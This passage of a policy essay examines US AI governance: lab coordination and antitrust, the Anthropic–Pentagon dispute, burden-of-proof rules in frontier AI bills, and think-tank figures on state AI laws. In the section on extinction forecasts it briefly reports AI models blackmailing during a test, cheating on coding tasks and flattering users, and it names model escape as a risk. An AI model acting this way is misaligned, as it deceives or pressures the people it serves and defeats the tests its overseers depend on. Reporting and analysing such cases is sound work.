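American labs have a legal reason to doubt that they can stop together. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products might be one. Amodei wrote that coordinating on the pace of development would need a government waiver, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

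They may have been thinking of different kinds of cooperation. Laboratories can exchange safety tests, or each decide independently to slow down, without much risk of harming customers. An agreement not to release a stronger model before a certain date would be much closer to what the law forbids. In a later statement of its policy aims, OpenAI said it would work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support". This fits Altman's position, but laboratories can share a testing standard without agreeing to stop.

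In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including those two remarks by Amodei and Altman. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (AP, 2026).

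The lawsuit gives Amodei's caution some support, because the executives' public remarks were enough to get their companies sued. The support is limited, since anyone can file a lawsuit and companies that announce similar policies have not necessarily agreed on them. If Amodei is right about the law, the premise that laboratories cannot agree becomes more plausible, at least until the government changes the rules, but if Altman is right, a laboratory can't use antitrust law as an excuse for carrying on.

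A waiver could also be good for business. Market leaders could slow down together without losing ground to each other, and might find ways to hold back newcomers. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, but supports safety talks and proposes another way to organise them. The administration has a stake too, since it opposes a slowdown.

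The scope of the waiver is better evidence than anyone's motive. AP describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for safety talks, but Law360 describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. A laboratory that only wanted to discuss safety should be satisfied with the narrow waiver and not mind government officials attending the talks, while one that wanted protection from competitors would be disappointed.

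### The Pentagon's version

Governments make the same appeal about one another. In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the military to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. He also wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic, which already supplied the military, refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human involvement. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance.

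Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. Anthropic refused to give way in late February. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

The officials had a serious point about authority, because voters cannot remove a company's executives. But it doesn't follow that the military needed permission for two things it said it did not intend to do. Officials had also threatened to force Anthropic to supply its model, which Amodei found hard to reconcile with calling the company a security risk.

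OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. One company refused and a rival took the work, as the necessity appeal predicts. However, OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If those limits hold, Anthropic's refusal may have lost it the contract without making the outcome less safe.

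## US bills on frontier AI and who has to prove what

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over who decides how the military may use a model. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress took up the similar question of who decides whether a company may release one. The main bills would all let the federal government block a dangerous model, and their sponsors disagree mostly about who would have to prove what first. Advocates on each side tend to present their answer as common sense or respect for evidence, but it depends heavily on whether they would rather risk blocking a safe model or allowing a dangerous one.

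### Three rules inside a burden of proof

People talk about the burden of proof as one thing, but a law that allocates it has to settle three:

- who must produce the evidence;
- how strong the evidence must be;
- what happens if nobody produces enough of it.

The last of these, the default, matters most for a new technology because the evidence is often missing. Suppose a company has trained a model and nobody has tested whether it could help someone shut down a power grid. With the same evidence, the company has to wait if the law requires approval before release, but can release the model tomorrow if the law requires the government to prove danger.

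A law can also split the burden, for example by making the company run the tests and hand over the results but leaving the government to show that the results are alarming. The company has the model, the training records and the engineers, so it can usually find things out more easily than anyone else. That is a good reason to make the company produce evidence, but it doesn't settle how strong the evidence should be or who should win when it is inconclusive.

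### How sure a regulator should be

MacCoun argued that the standard of proof should depend on which error is worse, and a little arithmetic makes this exact. Let p be the probability that a model would cause serious harm if its developer released it. Blocking a model that would have been harmless costs B, and releasing one that does serious harm costs R. Releasing then has an expected cost of p × R, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Blocking is the better bet when:

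p × R > (1 − p) × B

which rearranges to:

p > B ÷ (B + R)

If a wrongful block causes 1 unit of harm and a wrongful release causes 99, the threshold is 1 ÷ 100, or 1 per cent. If each causes 1 unit, the threshold is 1 ÷ 2, or 50 per cent.

Two regulators could therefore agree that a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing serious harm, and one would block it while the other allowed it, without either misreading the evidence. More testing would settle their dispute only if it moved the estimate below 1 per cent or above 50 per cent. Otherwise they have to argue about how bad it would be to wrongly block a model or wrongly allow one.

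The harm from a wrong decision depends on what the regulator does. A two-week block does less harm than a permanent one, and if that harm is 0.1 instead of 1, the threshold drops from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. It can therefore make sense to order a short halt on thin evidence and require much better evidence to extend it. Someone who fears that officials will use the power to punish companies they dislike should add that to the harm of a wrongful block. Raising that harm from 1 to 10 raises the threshold to about 9 per cent. A wrongful release does more harm if the model is open-weight.

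Nobody has measured these harms for AI, so anyone can choose numbers that give the threshold they already wanted. The formula is more useful for working backwards from a threshold to the values it implies. Someone who would block a model only if catastrophe were more likely than not is treating a wrongful block as at least as bad as the catastrophe, and readers can fairly ask whether they believe that.

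### The bills of late 2026

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious proposals were before Congress on 4 December. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee tests of advanced models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing a model, so missing or unclear evidence would count against the developer. Independent organisations would do the checking. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had already argued that Congress let technology companies regulate themselves on social media and failed. That is a reason not to take companies at their word, but it supports outside supervision in general more than licensing in particular. Schiff's press release, carried by Targeted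 News Service, calls the rules "commonsense", a label that gives no reason to support them.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues, who openly favour strict rules, think this is the strongest of the three.

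Maloy, the draft's only Republican backer, says companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In the same release, Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". So the sponsors want developers to carry the burden of proof in ordinary cases and the government to carry it in emergencies. This makes some sense because an emergency order may take away a product that people already rely on.

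The timing is odd, though, because the emergency power would start almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. In the meantime, the government could halt a model without most of the measures meant to help it decide when to do so.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The limit could apply before anyone had shown a particular model to be dangerous. This is the most demanding burden in any of these proposals, and its supporters would need to argue that the growth in capabilities is itself dangerous.

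The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original version on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, sets no binding federal safety standards. Companies would have to produce plenty of evidence, but the government would still have to decide what counted as too dangerous.

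*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another approach Senate negotiators have discussed, a September draft that combines a blocking power with a duty of care. A duty of care normally works after the fact, when someone who has been harmed tries to prove that a company was careless. That is too late to prevent a catastrophe, but the duty gives companies a reason to test carefully and keep good records.

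The table sets these three proposals beside a draft that Anthropic wrote.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who can stop it | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary | Depends on the standards the government writes |
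| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The government, by blocking it | The company can release it |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators the company may pay | A federal court, if Commerce asks | The company can release it |

### Anthropic's draft

In June, Anthropic called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026). On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices, and many safety advocates were dismayed.

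*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would require the Commerce Department to show a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk before the government could block it. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

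These conditions put numbers on the size of the harm but not on its probability, and they require the danger to be close. A decent argument for requiring this is that a government facing a distant danger can wait, learn more and act later. But acting later may not work if thousands of people have copied the model's weights, or if the model has already escaped. A 20 per cent chance of catastrophe at some point in the next two years is far above the 1 per cent threshold, yet a judge could reasonably find that it was not imminent.

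Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also found that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators. It would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

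In the formula's terms, the judge must count B but isn't told to count R. If R were zero, the threshold would be 100 per cent and the government would need certainty. No sensible judge would go that far, because the government can only bring a case by alleging mass casualties or enormous damage. But the instruction still pushes the threshold up, and a reader who isn't looking for the omission of R could easily mistake it for ordinary fairness.

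The draft also sets weak rules for who produces the evidence. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves. A laboratory could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The fee rule wouldn't prevent this, because a laboratory that disliked one year's findings could hire another evaluator the next.

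### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that policymakers had wanted to see what the company's June proposals might look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like. He said the harm thresholds came straight from California law and probably needed another look. He also promised to revise the part that overrides some state laws.

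Cimino said that courts should apply a meaningful standard of proof because the power to halt a model is "substantial" and needs safeguards against abuse. He accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He based his approach on how courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces and from chemicals.

Anthropic has some reason to fear abuse. The Pentagon blacklisted it, and in June, according to Techdirt, the Trump administration put export controls on two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration acted because of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had reported to the government. Anthropic shut off access to both models. A company with that experience could sincerely believe that a wrongful block would do serious harm.

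Anthropic could also want a high bar for commercial reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted in June that the company was preparing to go public. Either motive would lead to the same draft, so the draft isn't evidence for one over the other.

Mowshowitz thinks workplace dangers are the wrong comparison, because they are ordinary harms, while a mistake with advanced AI might be permanent. Workplace law is also quicker than Cimino's description suggests, since a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz would have the government take a dangerous model down and argue about it afterwards, with a fast way for the company to challenge the order in court. He points out that the government already acts first, as it did with Fable 5, but without a proper procedure.

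Cimino wants a court that acts quickly, and Mowshowitz wants a prompt hearing after the government has acted, so their positions are closer than their tone suggests. They disagree about whether the model stays available while the judge decides. Mowshowitz's position is stronger if the hearing really is prompt, because wrongly blocking a model for a few days does little harm. It is weaker if an administration can keep finding new reasons to order short blocks, which is roughly what a company in Anthropic's position would worry about.

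Mowshowitz's other objection is harder to answer. The laboratory would choose the contractor that evaluates it, and that contractor would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the laboratory. The government would therefore have to prove its case with the contractor's evidence.

The congressional offices that received the draft knew who had written it, so none of this makes it stealth advocacy toward Congress. Hashim also says the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape or automate AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

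### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

Opponents of new AI rules often say that policy should be evidence-based, which is hard to disagree with. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell say they value evidence highly, but argue that requiring too much of it before regulating makes governments systematically neglect certain risks. New or hard-to-measure harms leave less evidence than familiar ones, even if they are just as serious. The researchers also note that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

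This history shows that a demand for proof can be a delaying tactic, but not that any particular person is using it as one. The dangers of tobacco and fossil fuels also turned out to be real, so delay was bound to look bad in hindsight. The 2023 classroom exercise on bioweapons is a counterexample, because 1a3orn was right to ask for better evidence than the exercise provided.

A better way to spot the tactic is to check whether the speaker welcomes rules that would produce the missing evidence, as someone who sincerely wants proof should. A company that demands proof of danger while keeping its own test results private is asking others for evidence it already has.

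Casper and his co-authors similarly conclude that governments should begin with rules that bring evidence to light. They list 15 goals for such rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Science, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and co-authors embrace the phrase "evidence-based AI policy", which Casper and his co-authors distrust, but the two groups recommend much the same thing. Bommasani and his co-authors argue that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. They say governments could encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

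The two papers agree so easily partly because they concentrate on who produces evidence. A law that makes a company publish its test results doesn't determine which result should stop a release. Legislators still have to choose a standard and a default, and Schiff and Anthropic disagree most about those choices.

Someone must also have the authority to act on the evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, Hashim notes, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. If audits revealed a new kind of danger, Congress would have to pass another law. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside auditing of AI, argued that a federal system that displaces state laws should at least be able to evolve. AVERI has an interest in rules about auditors, but its argument is sound.

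### Can anyone disprove a forecast of extinction?

Casper and his co-authors worry about people who demand too much proof of danger. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the essay that set off the argument about salaries at MIRI, the founders of Mechanize complain instead that people who forecast human extinction are asking for a disproof nobody could give.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods give AI systems strange goals that their makers did not intend, and that a superhuman system would kill everyone in pursuing them. The critics want the theory to predict something about today's models that could turn out to be false. They agree that asking to see a hostile superhuman AI would be unreasonable, but they say a theory that makes predictions only about future machines is unfalsifiable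 in practice.

Yudkowsky and Soares list some evidence from existing models in the book's online supplement, including blackmail during a test, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery of users. The Mechanize founders reply that these are familiar human vices. Such behaviors fit the theory that models pick up human motives from human writing at least as well as they fit the theory that models have alien motives. This is a good objection to the evidence for alien goals, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a very powerful system with ordinary human vices could also do terrible things.

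One of the book's two replies to the charge that its forecast can't be tested is that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the details. Nobody can say where each molecule will go when an ice cube falls into hot water, but the ice will melt. The comparison supports the forecast less than it seems to, because the theory of heat had passed many tests before anyone relied on it for ice cubes, and the Mechanize founders say the forecast lacks a theory with that kind of record.

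The other reply is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares think the central difficulty is the gap between systems weak enough to study safely and the first one strong enough to kill everybody. Experiments on the weak systems may reveal little about the strong one. If so, the lack of a decisive early test comes from the nature of the danger and wasn't invented to win an argument. But then bad behaviour by today's models, like good behaviour, is weak evidence about superhuman ones, which makes the list in the supplement much less persuasive.

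The claim that superhuman AI will be safe is just as hard to test in advance. The Mechanize founders show that the case for extinction is weaker than its proponents' confidence suggests, but that doesn't make the probability of extinction zero, and a regulator would still have to estimate it.

Their complaint is strongest when R is very large. If extinction is a million times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold falls to about one in a million. No developer could show that the risk from a new kind of system is that small, whatever the test results, so the burden of proof would in effect be a ban.

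A ban may be right, and people can argue for one honestly. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, openly call for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. An advocate disguises a call for a ban by asking only for "more safety testing" while knowing that no result would be good enough. An advocate on the other side can disguise a call for permission by asking only for proof of imminent danger, which may not exist until the harm has begun.

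Anyone who openly argues for a burden of proof should therefore say which mistake they fear more, why the side carrying the burden should produce the evidence, and what result would change their mind. Cimino gave a reason for involving a court, but in his answer on blocking models he gave no reason for telling the court to weigh only the harm of a block. Maloy gave a reason for making companies show their evidence, but the government has yet to write the standards that will help determine what counts as a pass.

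## Think-tank reports and paid messages in the fight over state AI laws

None of the main federal bills of late 2026 would override stronger state laws. Much of the AI industry had spent the previous year and a half asking Congress for such an override, which lawyers call preemption. Think tanks supplied numbers for this campaign, and political groups paid for messages, in some cases hiding who was paying.

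A think tank is an organisation that researches public policy and tries to get its conclusions to policymakers. Some resemble university departments and others campaign groups. Foundations, companies, governments and wealthy individuals fund them with general grants or by paying for particular projects.

Most American think tanks are tax-exempt charities. They must make their annual tax returns public, but they can remove donors' names first, and no general rule requires them to disclose who paid for a report. Tax law limits how much a charity may lobby, but it doesn't count "nonpartisan analysis" as lobbying, even if the analysis takes a side, provided it gives the facts fully enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. This exception gives think tanks a legal reason to present advocacy as analysis, but its requirement to give the facts fully is also a fair standard for judging their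 reports.

### The campaign for preemption

In the summer of 2025, supporters of preemption failed to get Congress to ban state AI regulation for ten years. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*, the order also called for a proposed federal law to override state ones, with exceptions for child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI. Legislators in both parties still kept regulating AI, as Levy reported in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (2026). In June 2026, a bipartisan proposal in the House would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

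The campaign also had money for elections. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) describes super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, working to block state rules and punish the legislators behind them. OpenAI's president helps fund one of them, according to Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026). On the other side, Public First Action announced a $15 million project in July to win Republicans and conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

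### "Over 1,000 AI bills"

A draft of Trump's order said state legislatures had introduced "over 1,000 AI bills that threaten to undermine" innovation. When Trump signed the final version, his technology adviser David Sacks said more than 1,000 AI bills were pending, News From The States reported.

The number was about right. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for paying clients, counted 1,136 bills in 2025. But MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) states that it defines "AI-related" broadly. The count includes bills on study groups, driverless cars, facial recognition and budget items that encourage investment in AI. Some of these bills help the industry, so not all of them threaten innovation. MultiState also counted paired bills in New York separately at introduction, although a pair often produces a single law.

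States had enacted 136 of the bills by late November, and only 26 of those put specific duties on private companies that build or use AI. Most of the 26 were narrow, such as a California law that requires food delivery platforms to let customers reach a human. Most of the other 110 restricted deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people.

"Pending" was also wrong. By December, states had passed some of the bills and rejected others. In 21 states, any remaining bills would expire at the end of the year, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* page.

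Other organisations counted the same year's bills and got very different totals. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), a reply from the Consumer Federation of America, gives figures from Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab and the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The Future of Privacy Forum's *State AI Legislation Report* (2025) counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. The totals differ partly because the organisations stopped counting on different dates, but mostly because they used different definitions.

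| Who counted | What they included | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything related to AI, broadly defined | 1,136 | 136 |
| Vanderbilt AI Law Lab | All AI legislation | 1,065 | 219 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private-sector AI | 210 | 16 |
| IAPP | General rules for private organisations | 56 | 6 |

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the bills for *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*. Adler judged that about 40 per cent weren't really about AI, and that about 90 per cent of the rest put no specific requirements on developers:

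1,000 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 60

Adler thought that at most 40 or so mattered for the most advanced AI, and that most of those would never become law.

The total includes bills on subjects that the order promised to leave to the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025) sorts 1,033 bills tracked by the National Conference of State Legislatures. About 12.5 per cent concerned government use of AI and 3 per cent child sexual abuse material, together roughly 160 bills. Another 10.5 per cent, or about 108 bills, concerned private-sector use, though some bills in other categories, such as health, would also bind companies.

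Opponents of preemption chose convenient comparisons too. Winters and Weiland point out that states consider nearly 250,000 bills of all kinds in a year, which makes 1,000 AI bills about 0.4 per cent of the total. But an AI company's legal costs don't depend on how many bills legislators write on other subjects. Most bills fail, but that is only mildly reassuring, because one strict law in California can affect every large developer.

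Supporters of preemption have a better argument that doesn't depend on the number. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, says the main problem is inconsistency, since a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations (Engine, 2026, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*). Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and supports preemption, had said that the vast majority of the 2025 bills were harmless. In January 2026 he argued that this had changed, because many new bills would impose real duties and bills on the same subject took different approaches (Hyperdimensional, 2026, *The AI Patchwork Emerges*). One in Missouri would require anyone who shared an AI-modified image to disclose the modification. One in Tennessee would make it a serious felony to train a model that could act as a companion.

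Ball was writing about proposals only two weeks into the year, and Engine later found that legislators had moved from broad frameworks toward narrower rules. Still, Ball named bills that readers could look up, as Adler had asked critics to do. The number of state laws doesn't measure their inconsistency, since ten identical laws would cause almost none, while two contradictory laws could make it impossible to sell one product in both states.

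### Colorado's 30,000 lost jobs

Colorado passed a law in 2024 to protect people from discrimination when AI helps make important decisions about them, such as whether to hire them or approve a mortgage. Companies would have to assess the risks, tell people when AI was involved and let them appeal. In August 2025, the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, published *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a forecast of the law's economic effects. According to its summary, job losses among developers and the wider technology sector could reach 30,359 in 2030, and economic output could be $5.5 billion lower.

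The researchers used REMI, a commercial model of the regional economy. An analyst enters a change, such as lower investment or higher costs, and REMI estimates the knock-on effects on jobs and output. Nearly everything in this forecast depends on how large a change the analyst decides to enter.

For developers, the Common Sense Institute (2025) started from a study of venture capital in Europe after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect. That study found that weekly investment fell by at least 17 per cent. The institute assumed Colorado's economy would grow by $28 billion in 2026 and that venture capital would grow with it, by $10,426 for each extra $1 million:

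- Expected growth in venture capital: 28,000 × $10,426 ≈ $292 million
- Loss at 17 per cent: $292 million × 0.17 ≈ $50 million

When the institute put losses on this scale into REMI, it got 328 fewer jobs in 2030. It then used a second figure from the European study, a 39.6 per cent fall in the money raised in an average deal, and got 764 fewer. It called this "a more likely scenario".

The institute reached 30,359 by applying the 40 per cent fall in money per deal to the whole technology sector's contribution to economic growth. Venture capital equals about 1 per cent of Colorado's output, while the technology sector accounts for 20 per cent. The institute gave no evidence that the sector's growth would fall as sharply as the size of venture deals, and most technology companies don't depend on venture capital.

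| What the institute assumed | Jobs lost in 2030 | Output lost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital growth falls 17% | 328 | $61 million |
| Venture capital growth falls 39.6% | 764 | $143 million |
| Technology sector's contribution to growth falls 40% | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Personnel costs rise by $99 million | 1,480 | $171 million |
| All production costs rise 1% in six industries | About 40,000 | Over $4 billion |

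The summary gives the third result but not the first two, so a legislator who read only the summary would see a figure about forty times the one the institute thought more likely. The summary also lists Colorado's projected loss in personal income as $8.9 billion. In the body of the report, that figure is the loss in business sales, and the loss in personal income is $4.1 billion.

The last row of the table has a different weakness, which is that the institute didn't base its assumed 1 per cent rise in costs on what compliance would involve. It chose that figure, which it calls "highly conservative", partly because it had little data and partly to show that even a small burden would do significant damage. If REMI's results shrink roughly in proportion, a rise of 0.1 per cent would eliminate about 4,000 jobs. The estimate for personnel costs is sounder, because it at least starts from what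 companies spend on technology for managing staff.

The institute did write that losses "could reach as high as" 30,359, and it published the smaller results and the assumptions behind them, so anyone who reads the whole report can find the leap. The body of the report does fairly well by the tax-law standard, but the summary does badly.

The report also leaves out most effects on consumers, "although surely residents also will bear costs". Colorado passed the law to benefit residents, such as someone a faulty system wrongly refused a mortgage. A study may reasonably cover only costs, but then it can't show that a law does more harm than good.

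The report doesn't name a funder. The institute describes itself as non-partisan and as "a leading voice for free enterprise", and says that business and community leaders founded it. A careful reader could guess the institute's sympathies from this, but not whether an AI company paid for the report. The 40 per cent figure would need to be justified regardless of who paid.

By June 2026, the forecast had been repeated without the institute's smaller estimates. The Colorado Sun's opinion column *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) warned that "by one estimate" the law had put $5.5 billion and 30,000 jobs at risk.

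The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, wrote that it had "calculated" that rules like Colorado's would cost Florida $38 billion. Young and colleagues report that this figure is based solely on an assumed 1 per cent loss of productivity. They cite estimates that AI might raise productivity by between 0.1 and 1.5 per cent. The assumed loss from regulation is therefore two-thirds of the highest estimated gain and ten times the lowest.

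The Colorado forecast is still untested. The state postponed the law until the end of June 2026, and in May its legislature was considering another bill on automated decisions, according to a fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2026). The Colorado Sun's columnist also cites a report from the Colorado Chamber Foundation, which found that companies had rethought plans to invest in the state. Evidence of what companies did would be better than a model, but a business group has an interest in finding such evidence.

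### A report in favour of state laws

In April 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and family life, published *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a defence of state AI regulation. Hayden examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 (12 per cent) contained rules specifically for companies or others that build or use AI, and only 12 states had passed such laws. Hayden concluded that there was no dangerous patchwork of state laws, and that they expressed a growing consensus among Americans.

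The 12 per cent figure depends on the same broad definition that made "over 1,000 bills" misleading, because the 276 laws include state budgets and university research grants. Counting these raises the total, which helps people argue that states regulate too much, but it also lowers the share, which helps others argue that they don't. Leaving out the 43 budget laws would raise the share to about 14 per cent. Since MultiState found 26 laws with such duties in 2025 alone, most of Hayden's 33 were probably new, which gives some support to people who fear a patchwork is forming.

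The claim of consensus is weaker. Hayden infers what the public wants from what legislatures passed, but legislators also respond to lobbyists, party leaders and each other. An opinion poll would be more direct evidence. Hayden says the laws share an emphasis on broad values such as transparency and safety, but almost any two AI laws could share those. Ball compared several bills described by their sponsors as transparency measures and found that they required quite different things.

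Hayden also quotes Sacks as saying that legislators had introduced 1,200 AI bills in 2026, then replies that the evidence hardly shows a patchwork of "1,200" laws, although Sacks had said bills. But Hayden explains which laws the report covers and where the data came from, and accepts that a well-drafted federal law could usefully override some state laws. The count of 33 seems sound enough, but it can't establish what Americans think.

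### Influencers and an AI-written news site

A reader can discount a think tank's report because the think tank's name is on it. In the spring of 2026, journalists and campaigners found messages about AI that didn't name the people or groups behind them.

Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED on a campaign by Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future. The agency running it, SM4, invited Lorenz to take part, and several other creators confirmed receiving similar offers. Marketing agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China's progress in AI. A sample script had the speaker worry that China might get "personal data from me and my kids". Two lifestyle influencers had already posted videos about the importance of American AI. They labelled the posts as advertisements but didn't name the sponsor.

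This is a clear case of stealth advocacy. A political group supplied the script, but a viewer would reasonably take it for one parent's own worry. The worry could still be justified, since China's progress in AI may well matter to American families, but hiding the sponsor deprived viewers of a reason to check whether it was.

The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, quotes Lorenz's article at length in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). The group calls the posts "undisclosed influencer ads", which is stronger than Lorenz's finding. The influencers had disclosed that the posts were advertisements, but not who was behind them.

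The second case began when Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that criticised Anthropic's draft bill, received an email from a self-described reporter named Michael Chen. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, investigated. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, published in April 2026, reports that Chen almost certainly doesn't exist. Acutus, the news site he claimed to write for, called its work "independent reporting" but had published 94 articles in under four months without naming any writers or editors.

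Johnston ran the articles through a program that detects AI-written text. It rated 69 per cent as entirely written by AI and another 28 per cent as partly so. Such programs can be wrong, but the site's public code supports the finding. The code includes a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and a box for background information for the AI to use. On a typical article, someone took 44 seconds to deal with all the problems an automated reviewer had raised, and published the article ten seconds later.

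The evidence about who paid for the site is much weaker. Johnston's headline says OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding it", and the article's summary cites links to Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for the super PAC. But consulting firms have many clients, and Acutus also published articles on pharmacies, cryptocurrency and franchising, which are odd subjects for an AI super PAC to pay for. The link justifies further investigation but doesn't identify the funder.

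Ten days later, the Tech Oversight Project wrote that research had "exposed" Leading the Future as the group behind the site. It stated as fact what Johnston had said only "appears" to be true, much as the Colorado columnist had left out the smaller estimates. People who campaign against hidden influence also have an incentive to make the evidence for it look as strong as possible.

### Researchers who fear Nvidia

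A company might also influence think tanks without paying them. Some researchers and policy experts have said privately that they are afraid to publish work that goes against the interests of Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips. They have heard rumours that the company tried to get critics fired or arranged hostile press coverage. These accounts contain no proof that Nvidia did either.

If the fear is widespread, it could bias published research on chip exports in Nvidia's favour even if the rumours are false. But people abandon papers for many reasons, and anonymous stories about a powerful company spread easily, especially among people who already oppose its policies. Named witnesses or documents would be much better evidence.

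### Counting industry influence in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to study corporate influence more systematically in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. Regulatory capture happens when the people who make or enforce rules come to serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms that can lead to it, including lobbying, political donations, hiring former officials and promoting studies that lack scientific rigour, and recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

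The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection on AI regulation and capture that experts on the team had gathered. The other 75 came from a search for Reuters articles published around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second, so the total of 249 partly reflects what the team had already collected. Even the Reuters articles show what journalists report, which may differ from what companies do most.

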